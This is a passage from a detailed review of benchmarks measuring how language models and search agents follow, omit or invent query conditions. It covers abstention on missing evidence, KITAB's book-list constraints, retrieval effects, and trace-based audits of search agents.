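| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 28% | 6% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 57% | 2% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 32% |

Olmo 3 7B had the lowest over-answering rate of the 39 set-ups, so a test like FaithQA's would have ranked it first. But it also refused nearly half of the questions that it had the evidence to answer. Over-answering was still the more common error in 34 of the 39 set-ups. FaithQA's finding that models tend to answer even when something the question depends on is missing therefore holds when answerable questions are included as a control, at least for open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

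A pair score can never exceed either of the scores on the separate contexts. Zhang, Peng and colleagues note that pair scores are lower, and suggest that good separate scores may not carry over to pairs, but a gap can appear even when the two results are independent. Gemma 4 31B answered 94.1% of the single-fact questions correctly with the evidence and abstained on 80.1% without it. Its pair score was 75.3%, which is what independence would produce. Pairing is useful because both error rates come from the same questions.

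Some over-answering also comes from memory, since a model's training data may have included the fact that the evaluators removed. All the models sometimes gave the correct answer without the evidence, and larger models in most families did so more often. Such an answer is true, but it breaks the explicit condition to use only the context.

The multi-fact questions are the most similar to FaithQA's missing-article questions, because the evaluators replaced one of several supporting facts. Over-answering was especially high on these questions, at 79% for Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning, but some of them may still have been answerable. More than a fifth of the rewritten contexts for the other question types failed a check by two students, whereas all 1,000 multi-fact items stayed in the test.

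Pairs matter for training too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-fact questions with the evidence and single-fact questions without it. The model then answered 63% of the multi-fact questions that lacked evidence and refused 62% of the single-fact questions that had it. It had apparently learned to decide by the type of question. Training on matched pairs raised its pair score on multi-fact questions from 30% to 61%. If an evaluation takes answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, a model can similarly pass by telling the sources apart.

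### Does reasoning help a model notice?

In the paired test, turning on reasoning raised over-answering in ten of the twelve models, even though working through a task step by step might be expected to reveal that something is missing. The rate doubled for Qwen3.6 27B. Part of that rise could come from models piecing an answer together from the remaining clues, but the rate also doubled, from 26% to 54%, on the single-fact questions, whose contexts people had checked by hand. For Qwen3.5 9B, the rate fell from 32% to 17%.

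In *AbstentionBench*, an earlier and broader study, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency. They combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, they deleted everything before the final question in existing problems and kept the original problems as a control.

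Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics, and they often made up the missing context. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Model size made almost no difference across the Llama family.

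The reasoning text often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so. These doubts are better evidence than GPT-4o's remark about Magellan's birthplace because they come before the answer, but they still don't show that the model had concluded the problem was unanswerable.

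Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training that rewards correct final answers makes models less likely to abstain, as do Zhang, Peng and colleagues. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came earlier, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included few questions of this kind.

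A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The study's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also depend on something that never existed. In one test example from HKU Business School, a user complains about using an iPhone in 2000 and asks for recommendations. The sample wrong answer agrees that the phone was immature and recommends an "iPhone 2 (2001)". In another example, the user asks for the line before the first line of a Chinese poem. Bang and colleagues generate questions about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and check whether the model declines to describe them. They create new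 questions for each evaluation so that models can't learn the test set in training.

Nothing satisfies all the conditions of such a query, so any candidate the model names is wrong. These tests are harder to interpret than missing-input tests. The prompt itself shows that Article 3 is absent, but a model needs to have learned when the iPhone came out to reject an iPhone from 2000. A model without that information may accept the user's premise. An evaluator would need a separate question about the release date to tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

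Results on the two kinds of test can therefore differ. Kirichenko and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general.

### Counting invented requirements

A missing input differs from most invented conditions because the query refers to what is missing. If a query mentions "Article 3" and the prompt doesn't include it, a short program could detect the gap by counting the attachments before the model starts. That program wouldn't stop a model from silently adding "before 1600" to a question about explorers that was already complete. FaithQA's response-evaluation tasks come closer to this second case when a model replaces "answers the query" with "summarises the article".

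Silent additions are easier to count when the model's task is to write down the requirements. Islam and Calheiros (2026), in *Intent Engine*, study requests about where to run software, such as "Deploy the service at the edge and keep storage utilization below 45%". ("The edge" means computers near the users rather than in a central data centre.) The model turns each request into a list of machine-readable requirements, and a program compares the list with the correct one. Ĉ(q), the set of conditions that the model appears to apply, is normally hidden, but here the model writes out its version of the set as its answer.

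They used 716 requests, of which 195 were invalid because they were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or outside what the system supports. The right response to an invalid request is to return no requirements. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of responses that contained at least one unsupported requirement was:

| Method | Share of responses | Number out of 716 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.3045 | 218 |
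| Instructions and worked examples | 0.1536 | 110 |
| Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.1341 | 96 |
| Intent Engine | 0.0084 | 6 |

Islam and Calheiros's own system, Intent Engine, instructs the model to fill in a fixed form without inventing numbers. Ordinary code then rejects unsupported or contradictory requirements, and the system looks up any values that depend on the current state of the machines. The fall from 218 to 6 therefore reflects the whole system, and the model on its own may invent numbers as often as before. Worked examples alone removed about half of the cases. They also tested the system without the lookup step, but reported only accuracy for that version, so it isn't clear which part prevents the inventions.

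The measure is slightly broader than invention in the ordinary sense, because it also counts requirements that a model writes after accepting an invalid request. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) uses the same requests but distinguishes mistakes from inventions. Writing "<" for "≤" is a mistake, whereas adding "run at the edge" to a request that names no location is an invention. A value that neither the request nor the machine data supports is also an invention.

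The test covered ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B invented something in 0.8% of its responses and Qwen3.5 4B in 1.3%, or about six and nine responses. A human checker agreed with 93% of a sample of the labels, so the difference between these two models is too small to mean much. Model families differed widely across all prompts, with rates of invention from 8% for Qwen3.5 to 61% for Llama 3. On valid requests, most models invented values more often than whole requirements.

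Models responded to invalid requests with omissions as well as inventions. They wrote requirements for 3,351 of 7,800 answers to these requests, or 43%. Most often they kept a readable part, such as a location, and dropped the rest without saying so. In 363 answers to contradictory requests, they wrote down both halves of the contradiction.

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often models wrongly rejected valid requests. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model rejected any of the 521 valid requests, and with it the worst model rejected 6.9%. The best configuration rejected 191 of the 195 invalid requests. Unlike in the abstention studies, reasoning combined with examples helped every model, possibly because Ahmed and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning modes and only asked the models to think step by step, so the models applied the rules in the prompt without the tendency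 to answer that those modes are trained to have.

These good results partly depend on tidy wording. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote each request in three ways: adding chatty sentences around it, reordering its parts, and turning it into a hurried list with typing errors. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 configurations tested, by up to 18.8 points. Chatty sentences made broken fragments look like normal requests, while reordering and lists hid contradictions. FaithQA's prompts label every article, so a model may be more likely to overlook a missing attachment in an ordinary email.

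## The same question with and without documents

To measure whether documents make a model better or worse at following conditions, an evaluator has to ask the same questions with and without documents. Otherwise, a gap in the scores may come from differences between the questions. Removing an input shows only how a model behaves when its documents are insufficient.

No FaithQA question appears both with and without documents, so the dataset can't be used to compare the two settings. Hao and colleagues report that models often omit parts of a query when retrieval is incomplete or noisy. But their omission questions include no retrieved text, and their article tasks mainly test whether a model notices a missing input, so neither isolates the effect of retrieval.

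### How KITAB holds the question fixed

Abdin and colleagues built KITAB, a set of 12,989 questions about books by 611 authors, for this purpose in 2023. A typical question asks for all books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Besides the author, 8,239 questions have one condition and 4,750 have two. The eight types of condition cover the title's first letter, its last letter, its number of words, the presence or absence of a person's name in the title, the presence or absence of a city's name in the title, and the year of publication.

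GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the questions in several settings:

- **No context.** The prompt contains only the question.
- **Self-made context.** The model first lists all the author's books from memory, then picks the ones that qualify.
- **Full context.** The prompt lists every book by the author in KITAB's records, with its year, and the model picks from the list.
- **Single item.** The prompt contains one title, and the model decides whether it meets the condition. This setting has only 400 questions, half with a title that qualifies and half with one that doesn't.

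A program grades the answers. It matches each title to the author's known books, allowing for shortened titles and small differences in spelling. A title with no match counts as irrelevant, meaning the author didn't write it or it doesn't exist. The program then checks whether the matched books meet the condition.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

These are GPT-4's results on the questions with one added condition:

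| | No context | Self-made context | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed books that are not by the author | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| Listed books that are by the author and meet the condition | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Listed books that are by the author and violate the condition | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Share of all qualifying books that GPT-4 found | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| Answers that were fully correct | 8% | 8% | 31% |

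Asking GPT-4 to write its own list first didn't help much. In one case, GPT-4 was asked for books with titles starting with "v" by Russell Fitzgibbon, a writer on Latin American politics. It listed "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", which meet the condition on the letter but not the one on the author.

The full list removed the invented books, but violations fell only from 24% to 21%. Abdin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that context "is not helpful for satisfying constraints". That comparison is misleading, because the two percentages have different denominators. Without the list, a quarter of the titles weren't by the author at all, so they could not count as violations of the other condition. As a share of the author's own books, violations fell from 24/75, or 32%, to 21%. (These are ratios of averages, so they are approximate.)

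If the author's name also counts as a condition, the share of listed books that broke at least one condition fell from 49% to 22%. The abstract's claim is therefore too strong, but the breakdown by type supports it more than the totals do.

### Which conditions the list helped with

In the next table, the two columns of violations include only books by the right author. The last two columns show the chance baseline and GPT-4's score.

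| Condition | Violations, no context | Violations, full context | Met by listing every book | Met by GPT-4, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published between two given years | 42% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Person's name in the title | 36% | 15% | 23% | 84% |
| No person's name in the title | 15% | 10% | 77% | 90% |
| No city name in the title | 8% | 7% | 92% | 93% |
| Title starts with a given letter | 15% | 20% | 10% | 79% |
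| Title ends with a given letter | 70% | 69% | 11% | 31% |
| Set number of words in the title | 22% | 37% | 47% | 63% |
| City name in the title | 12% | 34% | 8% | 66% |

The large improvement on publication years accounts for all of the overall gain. The average violation rate on the other seven types, weighted by the number of questions, rose from about 24% to 28%, but GPT-4 found many more of the qualifying books on most of these types.

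The list states each book's year, so the model only has to compare numbers. Without the list, it has to remember the year. To check the other types of condition, it needs only the title and some general knowledge about names, so recalling the title is nearly enough.

Errors in the answer key may also account for part of the improvement on years. In a published example, KITAB's list of books by Gabriel García Márquez dates *The Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, though the novel came out in 1975. If a question asked for his books from the 1970s, a model given this list would omit the novel without penalty, while a model using the correct date from its training would include it and be marked as violating the condition. Errors like this favour the full-context setting, and 37% of the one-condition questions are about years.

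GPT-4 was bad at the "ends with" condition both with and without the list. With the list, violations rose from 54% to 69% of all books in its answers, but the recomputed share hardly changed. The raw figure rose because books by other authors, which had made up 23% of the answers, disappeared. Given the full list for García Márquez and asked for titles ending in "a", GPT-4 chose *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, and missed *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*.

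When given one title at a time, GPT-4 correctly judged whether it ended with the required letter 80% of the time, and Abdin and colleagues infer that this condition is easier to check on one title than on a list. The low score on lists could instead reflect how few titles qualify, about 11 in 100. A model that is right 80% of the time, both for titles that qualify and for those that don't, would accept about 9 of those 11 and also 18 of the other 89. Only a third of the titles it accepted would qualify, close to GPT-4's 31%. However, this model would find 80% of the qualifying titles, and GPT-4 found 46%, so working with a list probably did make the task somewhat harder.

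For "no city name", GPT-4 scored 93%, barely above the baseline of 92%. It included 91% of the titles it should have listed and, by a rough calculation from the averages, about 80% of those it should have left out. On single titles it was right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the 54% is based on a few dozen titles at most. The 93% score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 applied the exclusion.

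The result for city names is hard to interpret for another reason. KITAB has 611 of these questions and 611 authors, so the questions probably include authors who never put a city in a title. For those authors, the right answer is an empty list, and KITAB's formulas don't define the share of violations in an empty list. If GPT-4 more often listed nothing when it answered from memory, the apparent worsening could come from how the program scored empty lists.

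### Two conditions at once

GPT-4's raw violation rate on questions with two added conditions rose from 35% to 46% when it received the full list. As a share of the author's own books, violations fell from 51% to 46%. With the full list, GPT-4 answered 19% of these questions fully correctly, compared with 31% of the questions with one added condition.

GPT-4 met both conditions 54% of the time. If it had met each condition 78% of the time, independently, it would have met both 61% of the time. The two-condition questions also ask about first and last letters far more often, and last letters were its weakest type. The result therefore doesn't show that the second condition overloaded the model.

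### What full context leaves out

KITAB covers one subject, and most of its conditions are about the spelling or wording of titles. A condition such as "not born in Portugal" depends on a fact about the world, so the closest equivalent in KITAB is its questions about publication year.

The full list is also much better than what a search usually returns. It contains every book in the answer key, nothing by other authors, and a date in the same format for each title. A real search might return half the books, a bookshop page and an article about someone else with the author's name. The comparison therefore measures how well a model filters a good list, the last step of retrieval-augmented answering.

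The settings also differ in the limit on answer length, which was 400 tokens without context and 1,000 with the full list. The prompt asked for a reason of one or two sentences for every book, so a limit of 400 tokens may cut off a long list. This probably isn't the main reason GPT-4 found so few books from memory, because it still found only 26% with self-made context, where the limit was 3,000 tokens.

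The scoring of word counts also limits the results. The program accepts titles that are one word too long or too short, but it also adds them to the answer key, so a model that takes the condition literally appears to miss them. In one published example, the condition is four words, but only six of the 17 titles in the key have exactly four words as printed, so a literal answer would find 35% of the key. On word-count questions, GPT-4 found 39% of the key, and 2% of its answers were fully correct. Leaving out these questions raises its overall rate of fully correct answers with full context from 31% to 38%.

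### Later models on the same questions

Microsoft researchers have since run KITAB on newer models. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka*, tested nine models in the same three settings. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, added o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Microsoft's own small Phi-4 models. The table shows a selection, with one added condition:

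| Model | Listed books that qualify, no context | Listed books that qualify, full context | Qualifying books found, no context | Qualifying books found, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 51% | 78% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 85% | 20% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 87% | 21% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 89% | 17% | 68% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 89% | 8% | 68% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 23% | 94% | 5% | 75% |
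| o3-mini | 38% | 94% | 4% | 76% |

Over two years, models became much better at filtering a supplied list. At most 6% of the books o3-mini picked from the list broke a condition, compared with 21% for GPT-4. Models hardly improved at answering from memory, and the small reasoning models did worse at it than GPT-4.

The two Phi-4 models are the most useful pair, because Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 with further training to reason before it answers. With the list, this training improved both measures. From memory, it made the listed books slightly more accurate but lowered the share of qualifying books found from 8% to 5%. As with the explorer question, reasoning can't supply candidates that the model never learned. (The researchers ran the two models at different sampling settings, so small differences between them mean little.)

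When violations are counted as a share of the author's own books, all nine models in Eureka violated conditions less often with the full list, by 13 to 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's violations fell from 29% to 13% with one condition and from 44% to 27% with two. These results are much stronger evidence against the 2023 abstract than GPT-4's alone, though publication years may again account for much of the drop.

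Last letters were still the hardest condition for all nine models, but they were also among the conditions where newer versions improved most. Balachandran and colleagues were puzzled that models did well on word counts but found few of the qualifying titles. The one-word tolerance in the answer key would explain this. It may also be why the share of qualifying books found stays near 70% to 76% in the table. If the four-word example is typical, even a model that made no mistakes would find only about 87% of them.

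Newer models have replaced all of these and probably filter a full list even better. Balachandran and colleagues describe the full-context scores as upper bounds for a system with almost perfect retrieval, so higher scores won't necessarily carry over to a system that retrieves badly.

### Documents and conditions on form

The list in KITAB contains the facts that the conditions are about. Many other conditions, such as "answer in fewer than 50 words" or "reply in French", don't depend on the documents, and documents might distract a model from them.

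In *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Dong, Song and colleagues (2024) kept the questions and conditions fixed and changed the number of retrieved passages from zero to ten. They used FollowRAG, which has about 2,800 questions from existing question-answering sets, each combined with one to four conditions on language, length, structure or keywords. Short programs check whether the answer meets the conditions, and GPT-4o separately grades whether it is right.

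For models with ordinary training, the share of conditions met dropped by more than 6% when one passage was added to the question. With ten passages, it dropped by more than 10% for the largest model tested, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The conditions were about the form of the answer, so missing facts can't explain the drop.

The cause is less certain. A passage makes the prompt longer and also makes it look like a standard question-answering exercise. The models' training included four sets of such exercises, which usually have short, plain answers, so a passage may have prompted that style. An evaluator could separate the two effects by replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length.

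Training can reduce the problem. When Dong and colleagues trained the same models on examples that combined conditions with retrieved passages, the drop at the first passage shrank to less than 3%. With passages, Mistral-7B met 47% of conditions after this training, up from 19%. Its score for correct answers barely changed, from 58 to 57, so the improvement would not have shown up in a test that measured only correctness.

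These were small models from 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. But they show that documents can either help or hinder a model in meeting a query's conditions. In KITAB, the documents supply a date the model would otherwise have to remember, while in FollowRAG they make it harder to follow an instruction the model could have followed without them.

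### Incomplete, noisy and conflicting retrieval

Retrieval can miss a condition before the model starts to write. If a search for "explorers from Spain who sailed round the world" returns only pages about Magellan and Drake, even a model that applies "from Spain" correctly has nobody to name. A low score for the final answer could result from either a bad search or a bad reading of the results. *CA-RAG* (2026) therefore evaluates the retriever without generating answers, and reports how many of the query's requirements the retrieved passages support.

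*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares retrieval and reading on 50 questions that need evidence from several news articles. In one setting, three models received every article with the needed evidence, plus 20 others. In the other, they received 4 to 200 passages retrieved from 609 articles. With the same questions and prompts, all three models answered more accurately with the full articles than with up to 100 retrieved passages. The two settings also differed in the irrelevant text they contained, so missing evidence isn't the only cause of the gap.

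Models can give incomplete answers even when they have all the evidence they need. In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), models wrote long answers from exactly the passages they needed and covered only 62% to 65% of the required content.

Poor documents can also be worse than none. *M4-RAG* (2025) tested models on questions about images from many cultures. On questions they had answered correctly without documents, the models kept only 40% to 60% of their correct answers when the retrieved text was mostly irrelevant, compared with 95% to 100% when it was highly relevant. Larger models were harder to mislead, but they were also less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good documents. These results measure correctness, so they show only indirectly whether models follow conditions, though a model that abandons a correct answer because of an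 irrelevant page will often break a condition as well.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) directly scores whether answers meet the conditions of a query. It turns 491 real queries from company systems into 983 cases with three kinds of bad retrieval: irrelevant documents, insufficient evidence, or documents that contradict each other. A typical query asks for a table of revenue by region, with "Data Unavailable" instead of an estimate where a figure is missing, and both sources cited if they conflict. Whether the last two conditions apply depends on the documents, so a closed-book version of the question couldn't test them.

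With irrelevant documents, the best of thirteen models met 83.8% of the individual conditions, but only 26.8% of its answers met every condition in the query. Miao and colleagues call this a collapse and see it as a separate difficulty in handling many conditions together, but multiplication may be enough to explain it. If queries average about 7.5 conditions and a model meets each one independently, the rate for individual conditions predicts the rate for whole answers to within about three percentage points for all thirteen models. The larger models' better results on whole answers would then follow from modest improvements on single conditions.

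When the retrieved evidence was insufficient, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer most often, in 42.7% of cases, and the worst model declined in 6.6%. When documents contradicted each other, no model pointed out the conflict in more than 44.3% of cases. All thirteen models did so more often when the query explicitly told them how to handle conflicts. Explicit instructions about missing evidence made a significant difference for only two models. The queries with these instructions were not the same as the queries without them, so other differences between the queries could explain part of either result.

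Miao and colleagues compare kinds of bad retrieval but report no results for the same queries with clean documents, so we can't tell how many conditions the models would have broken anyway. FollowRAG includes a control without documents, but it only tests conditions on the form of the answer. KITAB tests factual conditions, but the only retrieved material it gives the models is a perfect list.

A test could combine these designs by asking which explorers from Spain sailed round the world and running the question in five versions: with no documents, with pages about all the relevant sailors, with unrelated pages added, with the page on one qualifying sailor removed, and with every birthplace deleted. Scoring each version separately would show whether irrelevant text leads a model to ignore the condition "from Spain", and whether the model ignores it when the documents no longer show who meets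 it.

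## What traces of search agents show about unchecked conditions

Suppose a user asks two search agents to name two explorers born in Spain who had sailed round the world by 1540, and both answer "Elcano and Urdaneta". One agent read about each man's birthplace and voyage. The other found a list of early circumnavigators and never looked up where anyone was born. Both agents get the same score if only the final answer is graded, but their trajectories (the full records of their reasoning, searches, page visits and answers) show that only the first agent checked the birthplaces.

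A reader can spot some broken conditions without seeing the agent's trajectory. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "Criteria Violation" for answers that break the terms of a task, such as a $260 item for a user who set a limit of $250.

### Conditions in any order and conditions in sequence

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between parallel and sequential conditions in a question. Parallel conditions, such as "born in Spain" and "sailed round the world", all apply to the same unknown, so an agent can check them in any order. Sequential conditions depend on an earlier result. For example, to find the birthplace of the captain who brought Magellan's last ship home, an agent must first identify Elcano. If it picks the wrong captain, even careful later checks will be about the wrong man.

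Many of the questions in this research come from two tests. BrowseComp questions each have one short answer that is hard to find, while DeepSearchQA questions require agents to collect scattered evidence from many fields. Sang and colleagues classified almost all BrowseComp questions as sequential and found both sequential and non-sequential questions in DeepSearchQA.

The types are less distinct than their labels suggest. The instructions for Sang and colleagues' classifier count a question as sequential if its answer is an obscure item that remains after many varied conditions are applied, even though an agent might check those conditions in any order. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked in BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA and three other tests for questions with at least three independent conditions, and found 215.

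### Answers that agents accept too early

Ko and colleagues track each condition separately. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the agent's trajectory step by step. For every candidate and condition, it records whether the retrieved evidence supports the condition, refutes it or leaves it open, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. They call a final answer "underverified" if at least one condition lacks supporting evidence. People who checked a sample of these verdicts agreed with 93% of them.

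The most accurate of the trained agents was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Its answers to the 215 questions divide as follows:

| | Evidence supports every condition | At least one condition lacks support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 38% | 19% |
| Wrong answer | 10% | 33% |

About a third of the correct answers were therefore underverified. Support still mattered, since 79% of the fully supported answers were correct, compared with 37% of the others. (Ko and colleagues attribute most of the supported but "wrong" answers to gaps in the answer keys.)

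An underverified answer doesn't necessarily omit a condition. The ledger counts only retrieved evidence, so if the model already knows that Elcano was Spanish and doesn't look it up, that condition lacks support. The agent's beliefs help to separate the cases. Ko and colleagues describe four patterns, which can occur in the same run:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent says that a candidate meets a condition, but has found no evidence.
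- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent has retrieved evidence against the candidate and doesn't reject it.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats searches without settling an open condition.
- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without ever addressing a condition.

Premature exit, in which an agent stops with conditions still unchecked, is the failure closest to omitting a condition. It occurred in 33% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs and 60% of runs by gpt-oss-120b with ReAct, a simple method that alternates reasoning and searching. The ReAct agent overlooked evidence against a candidate answer in only 10% of its runs.

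### SearchAtlas: following a condition to the answer

An agent can search for a condition and then not use what it finds. To detect this, Sang and colleagues turn each trajectory into a graph. Its points are the question, the searches, the answer and the model's prior knowledge, and its arrows show what contributed to what. An arrow from the question to a search means the search targets one of the question's conditions. An arrow from a search to the answer means the answer uses a fact the search retrieved. If a name appears in a search but in neither the question nor any earlier result, an arrow from prior knowledge to that search shows that the model supplied the name.

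A program extracts the searches and detects many of the conditions they target, and a language model then traces the evidence for one search at a time. Sang and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with 100 drawn by people and measured an average F1 of 0.86 for the arrows. When they asked GPT-5.2 to draw whole graphs in one step for the 50 BrowseComp cases in that set, it missed most of the arrows and scored 0.07.

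Agreement was highest for arrows from the question to a search, at 0.96, and lower for arrows that carry evidence, at 0.77. The first figure may be too high, because the annotators saw the program's arrows from the question while they worked.

Sang and colleagues then analysed 1,350 trajectories, from five agents that each answered 270 questions. They score three properties of each graph:

- **Shape.** For parallel conditions, evidence should lead directly to the answer. For sequential ones, it should form a single chain.
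- **Grounding of conditions.** For parallel conditions, this is the share that appears in searches directly supporting the answer. For sequential ones, it is the share that appears along the longest path to the answer.
- **Prior knowledge.** The score falls if unsupported knowledge enters the answer or, for parallel conditions, the searches behind it.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the combined score predicts correctness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong run by the same agent, and it would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

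| Questions | Shape only | With grounding | With prior knowledge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| WebWalker-Hard, parallel | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

Some of the results behind these averages depend on very few runs. One agent, which used the small Qwen3-32B model, answered only six of the 150 BrowseComp questions correctly (4%), so its AUC of 0.880 depends on those six runs.

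Counting the conditions that an agent mentions in its searches is a poor test of whether it follows them. On BrowseComp, the share of conditions that appeared in any search had an AUC of 0.459, no better than guessing, while the share that appeared along the main path to the answer had an AUC of 0.764.

These results don't show that neglecting conditions caused the wrong answers, because easy questions may produce both correct answers and tidy graphs. Sang and colleagues found that simple measures such as the number of searches and page visits predicted correctness much less well than the graphs did, so difficulty could explain the results only if it affected the graphs in some way other than by making searches longer. Comparing correct and wrong runs on the same question would be a stronger test.

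The graph score also predicted correctness more accurately (77.6%) than GPT-5.2 did after reading the full trajectory (73.8%). Always predicting "wrong" would have been about 58% accurate. Part of the gap may come from calibration. Sang and colleagues set the graph score's threshold using other questions, while GPT-5.2 predicted failure too often and recognised fewer than half of the correct runs.

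### Good support for wrong answers, and poor support for right ones

Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the graph score and the result disagreed. In 68 of them, a wrong answer had a high score. One agent decided without evidence that the clues in a question pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic. It then searched for the question's conditions together with his name, and kept him as its answer even after retrieving facts that contradicted those conditions. The graph looked coherent because the searches used the conditions and led to the answer.

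This case shows a limit of the grounding measure, which records whether an agent used a condition in a search that contributed to the answer, but not whether the evidence confirmed that condition. A search for "Magellan birthplace Spain" counts as using the condition "born in Spain" even if the page it returns says Portugal. Ko and colleagues' ledger would mark that condition as refuted, but it doesn't show how the agent uses evidence from one search in the next.

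In the other 32 runs, the answer was correct but had a low score. Many of these agents ran too many near-duplicate searches, which spread the support thinly across the graph. A smaller number relied on prior knowledge that happened to be right. Only the second group is a concern for someone who wants to know whether an agent checked its answer, but a low score alone doesn't show which group a run belongs to.

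### SearchAuditBench: why runs fail

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, approach the problem from the failures. They ran eight open-weight models on questions from five tests, including BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, and collected 3,288 runs with an answer they could grade. Of these, 1,674 were wrong. They discarded cases in which, for example, the answer key was at fault or no single error stood out, which left 1,243 failed runs. They published these as SearchAuditBench, with the decisive error in each run and one root cause for it:

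| Root cause | Share of failed runs | Median position of the error in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source | 16.5% | 59% |
| Fact attached to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | 100% |

In "constraint neglect", the agent accepts a candidate that breaks a firm condition, although the trajectory already contains the information that shows the conflict. In one example, the user asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because the sum of two positive cubes is never a cube. The agent answers 1729, which is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways but isn't itself a cube. The early part of its reasoning already states that 1729 isn't a cube.

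The definition of neglect is narrow, since the agent must already have both a candidate and the evidence against it. This helps to explain why neglect appears late in a run. A case counts instead as a coverage gap if the agent never looked for the evidence that a condition requires, and as candidate mismanagement if it settled on a candidate because the most striking clues matched. Both can also leave a condition unchecked, so the share of failures that involve an unchecked condition is probably well above 19.1%.

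The 19.1% is also not the rate at which agents neglect conditions. The 238 cases are 7% of all 3,288 graded runs, but the 7% leaves out any neglect among the discarded failures and the correct answers. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that many correct answers could also involve neglect, if every condition an agent left unchecked counted as neglect.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model proposed errors and causes, and one of four annotators from the research team then made the final decision for each run. No second person labelled the same runs, so nobody knows how often two annotators would agree. Liang and colleagues' best automated auditor chose the same cause as the annotator in only 55% of cases, which may be because the task is difficult or the categories overlap.

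### Does more searching lead to neglected conditions?

Liang and colleagues found that coverage gaps made up a smaller share of failures for agents that searched more. Across the eight agents, the median number of searches and page visits per failed run ranged from 5 to 75 and had a correlation of −0.88 with that share. Coverage gaps made up 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. Among the agents that searched most, more than half of the failures were candidate mismanagement or constraint neglect.

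They conclude that more searching moves failures to later stages "rather than removing them". Their figures can't establish the second part, because the shares always add up to 100%. Suppose one agent fails on 60 of 100 questions, with 31% of its failures from coverage gaps, and an agent that searches more fails on 40, with 17% from coverage gaps:

| | Searches little | Searches a lot |
|---|---|---|
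| Failures from coverage gaps | 19 | 7 |
| All other failures | 41 | 33 |
| Other failures as a share of all failures | 69% | 83% |

The second agent has fewer failures of both kinds, even though the share of other failures is higher. The correlation is also across eight different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model searches more. With only eight points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to −0.46.

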